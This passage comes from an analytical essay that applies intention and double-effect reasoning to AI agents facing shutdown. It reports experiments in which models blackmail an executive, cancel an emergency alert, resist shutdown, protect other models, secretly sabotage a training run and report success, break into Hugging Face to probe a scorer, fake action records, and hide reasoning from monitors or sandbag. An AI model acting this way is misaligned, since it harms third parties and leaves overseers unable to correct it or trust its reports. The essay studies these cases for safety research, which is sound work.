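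This would turn a rule about good modelling into a criterion of closeness. But the rule covers only logical relations, and Fitzpatrick pointed out that even a crushed skull does not logically entail an injury. Someone would have to extend the rule to constitutive relations and decide which relations those are.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner faced the same choice in a version of the trolley problem. The side track loops back to the main track, so the trolley must hit the man there to stop before it reaches the five. The person who pulls the lever intends only the hit if the model has separate variables for the hit and the man's death, but also intends the death if one variable covers both. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner think a single variable is appropriate if the agent cannot even imagine hitting the man without killing him. This is close to Bennett's later standard, which also depends on what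 people find inconceivable. Such a standard is awkward for a machine because a world model can contain separate variables for almost any two facts.

Beckers and colleagues extend causal models so that a modeller can keep tied variables and state the constraint between them. With the constraint that the overseer is unable to use the button if and only if it is disabled, guaranteeing either fact would presumably guarantee the other, so both would count as intended. That seems right, but the modeller would still have to know to include the constraint.

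### Editing the prompt

The analysis so far requires access to the agent's model of the world. Ward and colleagues also give a behavioural version of their definition, in which an observer fixes an outcome in the environment and checks whether the agent acts differently. They prove the two versions agree for an agent that always does as well as possible after such changes and departs from its default behaviour only to gain something.

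They first apply the behavioural version to agents trained on CoinRun, a video game in which the coin is normally at the far right of the level. When researchers put the coin directly in front of one agent, it still ran to the end, so the coin was not a sufficient reason for its behaviour. Another agent, trained with coins in many places, changed course.

They then tested GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 language model. When a user reported a possible heart attack and asked about chewing aspirin, GPT-4 told the user to call for help and not to treat the problem alone. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin. On the behavioural definition, this is evidence that GPT-4 intended the user to get medical help. In another test, GPT-4 had to make the user say "banana". It stopped hinting once the user said the word, but carried on if the user said "apple". When the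 instructions added that the user would say "banana" only after "monkey", it first tried to get the user to say "monkey" and then changed its approach.

The last case is more troublesome. A user asked GPT-4 to translate French instructions for making C-4, an explosive, and it did. When the user added that he already knew how to make C-4, GPT-4 refused. Fixing the outcome, the user's knowing how to make C-4, changed GPT-4's behaviour, so a simple application of the definition implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach him.

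Ward and colleagues offer two interpretations. GPT-4 may not have recognized what the French text was for until the added sentence named the explosive, in which case the definition gives the wrong answer. Or it may have recognized this from the start, and the explicit mention led it to put harmlessness ahead of helpfulness, in which case it may have intended the result. On both interpretations, the added sentence changed more than the user's knowledge. A better test would also include a prompt in which the user names C-4 without claiming to know how to make it. If GPT-4 refused that request too, the user's knowledge probably wasn't the reason it refused.

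Some later work helps with such tests. It can be hard to tell whether a model's answer has changed or only its wording. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) describes a method that compares the substance of replies rather than their exact words. In the translation case, it could compare whether the model translated or refused. *Causal state binding predicts action control in language agents* (2026) reports tests that avoid the difficulty by limiting the agent to six actions, such as choosing an option, vetoing or deferring. The researchers change the agent's stated reasons or memories and fix the expected action in advance, without showing it to the model. They also check that irrelevant cues do not have the same effect, a kind of control the translation case lacked.

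Other results make a changed action harder to interpret. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), researchers interrupted an agent's reasoning at 240 points and added one sentence, which in some trials claimed that the agent's second-choice move was correct. The less likely the agent was at that point to make its eventual move, the more the sentence tended to sway it (a correlation of −0.42). Timing explained part of this, since sentences added later had less effect. An agent may therefore change its action after an edit because it was undecided, regardless of the outcome the edit was supposed to guarantee.

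An unchanged action can also mislead, because the agent may be unable to find a better one. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) measures how far models use their abilities, and reports that most of the models tested from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI were not fully goal-directed. That weakens the case for treating such models as the ideal agents in the proof. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) combines behavioural tests with probes, which try to read information about the goal from a model's internal activity. The agent handled intermediate goals well, but irrelevant objects that looked like goals affected its behaviour. Such probes might eventually show whether the model represents a broken hand as the cause of an unpressed button.

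Asking a model what it intended is unreliable. In experiments reported in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers put a word into a Claude model's reply and then asked whether the model had meant to say it. The model typically answered, correctly, that it had not. But if the researchers also inserted the corresponding concept into the model's earlier internal activity, the model claimed it had intended the word.

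Several recent measures use the word "intention" for something else. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) bases its "deceptive intention score" on how much more often a model is right when the answer is yes than when it is no, on equally hard questions, and warns that the score alone cannot confirm deception. In *Intentionality is a Design Decision*, Chiappetta and Mahari (2026) propose rating AI systems from 0 to 4 on purpose, foresight, initiative, persistence and coherence, then averaging the ratings. They say this is not a validated benchmark. It could help to decide how much supervision a system needs, but it would not separate means from side effects, since Bratman's two bombers would both get high ratings.

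One can also ask what the designers intended, rather than what the system intended. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) adapts the definition in Ward and colleagues so that an outcome is intended if causing it is the reason for the algorithm's structure. This helps in judging a company that builds a deceptive system on purpose, but it does not cover a lorry whose designers only wanted parcels delivered. Researchers have not settled on any formal definition of intention, and *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) notes that a standard textbook called the attempt to find one "the road to hell".

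### Scoring a plan as if it had not touched the button

A designer may not need to detect a forbidden means if the system has nothing to gain from it. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) aims to remove that gain. The designer marks as "delicate" a part of the world that is easy to manipulate and hard to write a good reward for. The system then scores each action as if the delicate part were in the state it would have reached under some default action, so the system gets no credit for anything it achieves by changing that part.

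In their demonstration, an agent is trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way is worth 1 point and the short way is worth 10, but a person is standing on the short way. An ordinary agent pushes the person into a river to get past. If the person's position is treated as delicate, the agent does not try to control it. The agent scores the short way as though the person were still there, so it takes the long way. It still responds to the person's position, and uses the short way if the person falls into the river for some other reason.

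The same method removes the reason for cutting the wire. In the earlier example, with a 20 per cent chance of a press, cutting the wire raised the score from 8 to 10. If both the button and the overseer's ability to press it are delicate, cutting the wire scores 8, the same as leaving it alone. Breaking her hand scores 7.6, because it still delays the lorry. These figures are also calculations. Treating only the overseer's ability as delicate would not be enough, because the path through the button would remain.

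Farquhar and colleagues state that an agent without an incentive over something may still affect it systematically as a side effect. In the tunnel example, if the shutdown signal is delicate, the lorry scores the tunnel as though the signal reached inside. It avoids the tunnel at the highest toll but takes it at the other two, where the tunnel still blocks the signal. In a simulation of a recommendation program, the method slowed the drift in users' preferences but did not stop it. Even random recommendations caused some drift, because users became more interested in whatever they saw. The method is therefore safe only where accidental effects are unlikely to do harm. Farquhar and colleagues call this condition stability and admit that it is hard to prove.

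An overseer's body does not meet that condition when heavy doors and power lines are nearby. The method can even increase the danger to her. If the designer marks her physical state as delicate, the system scores every plan as if she were in her default state, so a penalty for injuring her no longer affects its choice. The system would not break her hand to stop her pressing the button, but it might do so to save a minute on the route. Double effect would still count that injury under its proportionality requirement.

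The designer could instead mark only her ability to press the button as delicate and keep an ordinary penalty for injuries. This requires separate variables for the broken hand and the inability to press, but merging them was the simplest way to make the guarantee test catch the broken hand. A model in which the broken hand causes the inability would serve both purposes, but the designer would have to know to draw that arrow. Farquhar and colleagues list this problem among the obstacles to using their method, since in real settings "it is unclear how to carve up reality".

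## Language-model agents facing shutdown

A language-model agent is a language model with tools, such as an email account or a command line, that carries out a task over many steps. Many of these agents write out their reasoning before they act. The text may include a goal, an obstacle and a step that would deal with it, which a bare ranking of whole plans does not include. If this record were accurate, an observer could identify an agent's means from it without diagramming the agent's beliefs. Since 2025, researchers have put agents into situations close to the button cases and varied the details, so it is possible to compare what the agents wrote with what they did.

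### Using the executive and removing him

The best-known experiments come from *Agentic Misalignment*, which the AI company Anthropic published in June 2025. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, describes the main one. Anthropic's Claude 4 inferred from fictional emails that a supervisor planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. and that he was having an affair. Claude threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. Simon Willison, in a piece also titled *Agentic Misalignment*, reports that Anthropic tested 16 models. According to VentureBeat, leading models blackmailed at rates of 65 to 96 per cent when they were threatened with replacement and their goal also conflicted with the company's.

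Lawfare describes a version without the threat of replacement. The agent had a mission, such as promoting American industrial competitiveness, and its company had moved in a conflicting direction. An apparent competitor then asked the agent for confidential plans. The researchers made clear that nobody would replace or punish the model for refusing, and that leaking would not improve its standing in the company. All 16 models were still willing to leak. The Decoder reports the opposite case, in which models facing replacement turned to blackmail even though their goals did not conflict with the company's.

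These conditions work much like the guarantee test. Promising a model that it will stay in service holds its survival fixed, and the models leaked anyway, so they did not leak in order to survive. Without a conflict of goals, the threat of replacement is the obvious remaining reason for the blackmail. When both are present, either may be reason enough, and the same overdetermination made the shared-line case hard to judge. But one condition involved leaking and the other blackmail, so they don't show that a given model would commit blackmail for either reason. Changing a prompt can also change more than the outcome it was meant to hold fixed, as GPT-4's refusal to translate the instructions for explosives showed.

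The conditions identify the end that a harm served, but not whether the harm was itself a means. In the blackmail case, the executive's fear is fairly clearly a means, because it gets him to cancel the shutdown and the plan fails without it. Exposing the affair is different, because the plan works best if he gives in and nobody finds out. The Decoder also describes a message to the executive's spouse, disguised as an automated security alert. Its purpose is less clear, since the secret is no use as a threat once the spouse knows it.

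In Quinn's terms, blackmail is opportunistic in its method, because it uses the executive's fear and his authority to cancel the shutdown. But he is also the person planning the shutdown, so without him the model would have had no problem to solve. Because the blackmail deals with an obstacle by using it, asking whether the model would be better off without the executive doesn't neatly separate opportunistic from eliminative agency.

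In another experiment, described by LawAI, the model monitored a company's emergency alerts and could cancel any it judged unimportant. The executive became trapped in a server room that was running out of oxygen, and the automatic call for help had to pass through the model. The Decoder reports that most models cancelled the alert when they faced replacement or a conflict of goals. In a chart that Willison reproduces, Claude Opus 4 cancelled it 65 per cent of the time when it faced both, and Claude Sonnet 4 did so 22 per cent of the time. Anthropic described the setup as "extremely contrived", according to Fortune (2025).

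This is eliminative agency, like the attack on the operator in the drone story, and the narrow reading applies again. The executive is already trapped, so he can't replace the model unless someone lets him out. If we delete his death but leave him locked in the room, the replacement still does not go ahead, so by the deletion test his confinement is the means and his death is a side effect. The constitutive criterion may not help either, because the lack of oxygen causes his death rather than constituting it. The plan does fail Quinn's test, because the model intends him to stay in the room, and staying there kills him.

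The models' written reasons do little to settle this. According to The Decoder, GPT-4.5 justified cancelling the alert as protecting "American interests", which is a goal but doesn't show what part the executive's death played in reaching it. A better test would have someone else carry out the replacement, so that the executive's absence made no difference. If the agent then let the alert through, it had cancelled the alert in the original experiment to get rid of him. Researchers could build this test on *Agentic Misalignment*, the UK AI Security Institute's public version of the experiments, which already lets a tester choose a scenario and change or remove the conflict of goals.

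### Maths problems and a shutdown notice

Palisade Research, which studies risks from AI, first reported results in 2025 from a shutdown test in which nobody is in danger. In the later version that Thorstad discusses, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues asked thirteen models to solve a series of maths problems, using a command to fetch each new one. Partway through, the model received a notice that its next request would trigger a shutdown. A model counted as resisting if it still answered later problems. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted in 88 to 95 per cent of runs.

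This is close to the cut-wire case. When the researchers then changed the instructions to tell the models to comply with a shutdown, resistance fell to 0 per cent in GPT-5 and 2 per cent in o3, but only to 72 per cent in Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted in 67 per cent of runs when it was told to shut down even if this interfered with its work. Its rate fell to 2 per cent only when the researchers told it to put shutdown above everything else.

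Google DeepMind's interpretability team replied that unclear instructions explained much of the resistance. As Thorstad reports, the resistance disappeared when the team told three leading models exactly how to comply, which was to keep requesting the next task. It stayed at zero when the team added that the models would be wiped and replaced by a more capable system. All the models also complied when the team moved the shutdown to after the models had handed in their answers.

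Moving the shutdown is especially informative because the model still faces shutdown but has no unfinished work. If the models had been resisting to survive, they should have resisted then too. It seems they were mostly trying to finish the problems. But that makes the interference a means to that end, like cutting the wire. The ambiguity in the instructions explains why a model put the maths ahead of the shutdown. Once it did, it had the ordinary reason to interfere that Soares and colleagues described.

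Clear instructions could also hide a weaker preference. A model that would rather keep running, but gives more weight to an explicit order, would behave just like one that does not care. Thorstad has other doubts about the evidence, since the test used a single task in which continuing did no significant harm, and most of the persistent resistance came from Grok 4. These are good reasons not to infer that future systems would resist shutdown in a catastrophe, the question that interests him. They matter less for finding out what the resistance was for, and a dull task may even help, since it gives the model few other reasons to keep going.

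An agent can also resist another agent's shutdown. In University of California research reported by Fortune (2026), models acted to preserve other models. The researchers suggested several explanations, including patterns learned from human writing, an aversion to harming other agents and "something resembling AI solidarity". A rule against interfering with shutdown would cover this behaviour, but a rule against self-protection would not.

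### Newer models

Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, published in May 2026, reports that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has committed blackmail in the blackmail evaluation, whereas Opus 4 did so up to 96 per cent of the time. Anthropic now thinks that the behaviour came largely from the model's initial training on text, and that later training, mostly on ordinary chat, failed to discourage it.

The perfect score may be misleading. Anthropic withheld full results for these scenarios from its report on Haiku 4.5, which Willison quotes, because the model often remarked that it was being tested and Anthropic did not trust its behaviour there to represent what it would do in a real emergency. The Decoder had already noted that Claude Opus 4 blackmailed people much more often when it believed the situation was real. The built-in scorer may also miss some blackmail. Louis Thomson, who studies how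 well such evaluations work, found that it counts an attempt only if the model mentions the leverage directly in an email to the victim.

Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, searched for other misconduct in models from six developers. To judge why a model acted, they looked at what it appeared to believe, which alternatives it had, what it wrote and how its behaviour changed in similar runs. In one fictional scenario, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro objected to a training run in a research project it was working on, but the project lead overruled it. Gemini wrote that cancelling the run openly would alert the team, who would probably restart it, so it needed to "intervene subtly". It secretly made the run ineffective and reported a success.

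Gemini interfered in 19 of 20 runs and hid what it had done in 11 of them. Ten of the other models never interfered secretly in 200 combined runs. Gemini's written reasoning contains both a means and a reason for preferring it, since the secrecy was meant to stop the team from restarting the run. Lynch and colleagues could test this by making an open cancellation final. If Gemini still hid its interference, the secrecy must have had some other purpose. They warn, however, that they adapted the scenario to particular models, and in 12 of the 20 runs Gemini mentioned that it might be in a test.

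Another of their cases shows how hard it can be to establish even that an agent foresaw a harm. A founder who is closing his company asks GPT-5.5 to help with messages to investors. The agent drafts a reply that leaves out a $35,000 payment to the founder and later removes the payment from a file, but never writes that it is concealing fraud. In a similar run, it recognizes that the founder's figure would mislead the investors and refuses to send it. The refusal shows that the model could recognize the problem, but not that it did so in the first run. If it did not, the harm to the investors was neither a means nor a foreseen side effect, and double effect would not apply to the agent's conduct.

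### Working out what an attack was for

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on computer-security tasks broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. This was not a designed experiment on motives, so investigators had to work out afterwards what the attack was for. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe six days of work at OpenAI in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra came from METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt from Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

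Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' raw reasoning, and 1.2 million entries from a message board that some 1,200 agents were using without permission. They also spoke with nine OpenAI researchers. About 700 of the agents took part in the attack. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the attack "seemed primarily motivated by" an effort to learn how the automatic scorer worked, rather than by a search for answers to steal.

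The agents had already worked out how to produce the answer to any of their tasks, but they believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and reject an answer obtained by the wrong method. This supports the conclusion above, because someone who already has the answers and breaks in anyway is presumably after something else. The situation was therefore a rough version of the guarantee test. One of the coordinating agents also hoped that Hugging Face's systems were connected to the programs it was supposed to attack, and it seemed to lose interest when other agents found no connection. An observer using Bratman's third role would treat that as evidence of what it had wanted.

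The agents wrongly believed that OpenAI's scorer read transcripts. They could have received full marks by submitting the answers they had, so the attack could not have served its apparent purpose. The investigators had to reconstruct what the agents believed to find that purpose, because anyone who looked only at the actual causes would have missed it.

There is less doubt about Hugging Face's role. The agents wanted information from its private systems, so the intrusion was a step in their plan, and in Quinn's terms they were using the company opportunistically. Many of them recognized that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but joined because they thought the results would help the group cheat and because they were generally inclined to help other agents. Hundreds of agents took part, so a statement about the attack's purpose may not be true of every one of them.

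The conclusion is plausible but less firm than the volume of evidence suggests. Wijk and colleagues could not question the model behind most of the attackers. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, although agents running on that model had joined the attack. They found that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about, and could not rule out that it had misled them. Roughly 7 per cent of the transcripts also contained records of actions that the agents had faked, though the examples they found were small tests and easy to spot.

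### Written reasons and decisions

Much of the evidence about Hugging Face was written reasoning, and an agent can write down a reason that had little to do with its decision. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) tested this with four models in the blackmail scenario. They took reasoning that had ended in blackmail, removed one sentence at a time, and had the model rewrite the reasoning from that point a hundred times. If the same idea came back later, they removed it again.

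Some sentences were about survival, such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations". These ideas usually stopped reappearing after one to four removals, and leaving them out barely affected whether the model committed blackmail. Sentences in which the model planned the blackmail had a larger effect. The steps towards the goal therefore seem to have influenced the decision more than the stated goal did.

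Macar and colleagues suggest that the sentences about survival are closer to rationalizations than to causes. They may be right, but the prompt still contained the emails about the shutdown, and a model could respond to that threat without restating it, just as someone can run for a train without telling herself that she wants to catch it. Still, the result shows that searching for statements about survival would be a poor way to find out the blackmail's purpose.

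A consideration can also affect a decision without appearing in the written reasoning. In another of their experiments, a model answered multiple-choice questions after reading that a professor favored a particular wrong answer. The researchers selected reasoning that reached that answer without mentioning the professor, then gave the model the same question without the hint, along with the beginning of that reasoning. The more of the reasoning the model received, the more often it chose the professor's answer. The hint had slightly biased many steps, so no single sentence was responsible. Similarly, an agent that closes a door on an overseer could write only about keeping the room secure, even if blocking access to the button had influenced each step of its reasoning.

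Editing the reasoning is not a reliable check either. When Macar and colleagues inserted handwritten sentences meant to discourage blackmail, the model's behaviour usually changed little. Sentences the model might have written itself at that point had a much larger effect and in some cases eliminated blackmail. When an edit fails to change the action, the reason may only be that the model was unlikely to have written the inserted sentence.

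Written reasoning is also becoming less informative in at least one leading model. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to put incriminating information in its reasoning and better at controlling what it writes there. Forkast reports that OpenAI's measure of this control rose from 16.1 per cent for Sol to 60.9 per cent for Astra. When testers told Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on a test without detection and sometimes got past the monitors on sabotage tasks.

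These findings come mostly from tests in which the researchers asked the model to hide something. OpenAI also found that Astra breaks safety and security restrictions less often than Sol overall, but it accepts that auditors will need methods beyond reading a model's reasoning. Gizmodo notes that several OpenAI researchers had already put their names to a 2025 paper that called monitoring a model's reasoning this way valuable but "fragile".

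If designers enforced a rule about means by rejecting any agent that wrote about harming someone to reach its goal, they would favor agents that left such statements out, whether or not those agents did less harm. The same pressure applied to planners' records. An agent's written reasoning is more useful for suggesting what to test. If an agent writes that it cancelled an alert because the executive was about to replace it, a tester can remove the planned replacement from the scenario and see whether the agent still cancels the alert.

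### Judging a means in a story

A model that can recognize a harmful means in a story might also avoid one when it acts. *Procedural Dilemma Generation for Evaluating Moral Reasoning in Humans and Language Models* (2024) introduced OffTheRails, which has 400 short test items built from 50 scenarios. Each scenario varies whether the harm is a necessary means or a side effect, whether it was avoidable, and whether it comes from an action or an omission. The researchers gave 80 of the items to people and to language models. Harm as a necessary means received lower permissibility ratings and higher intention ratings than harm as a side effect. The ratings showed no credible difference between actions and omissions.

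The models' ratings of intention call for caution because the models often gave a neutral answer instead of a judgment or chose the lowest possible rating. GPT-4, which helped write the stories, also had trouble distinguishing means from side effects when it wrote both versions of a story at once.

*CORDA* (2026) gives models a ranked list of moral rules and checks whether their choices follow it. In its footbridge example, the highest rule prohibits direct physical harm to humans, and a lower one says to minimize the number of people harmed. A model that refuses to push may be responding to the word "direct", so its refusal does not show whether it distinguishes means from side effects. The prompt also mentions the large person's death separately from the push that stops the trolley, and this same separation let the push pass the deletion test.

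A model that judges a story has no task of its own to finish, and OffTheRails tests a single answer rather than conduct over many steps. The agents that attacked Hugging Face recognized that the attack was wrong and joined it anyway. Still, moral reasoning and behaviour are related. When Anthropic trained a model on examples of refusing to misbehave in situations much like its tests, its rate of misconduct fell only from 22 to 15 per cent. Rewriting the examples to include deliberation about values and ethics brought the rate down to 3 per cent. Training a model to advise users who were tempted to break norms or escape oversight had a similar benefit, although it was the users who faced the dilemmas in that training.

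So teaching a model to reason about such choices can change what it does. But these tests count acts such as blackmail, sabotage and framing someone for a crime, without comparing them with equally serious harm caused as a side effect. A model could get a perfect score by avoiding both kinds of harm equally, so its designers could not learn from the score whether it gives any weight to the difference.
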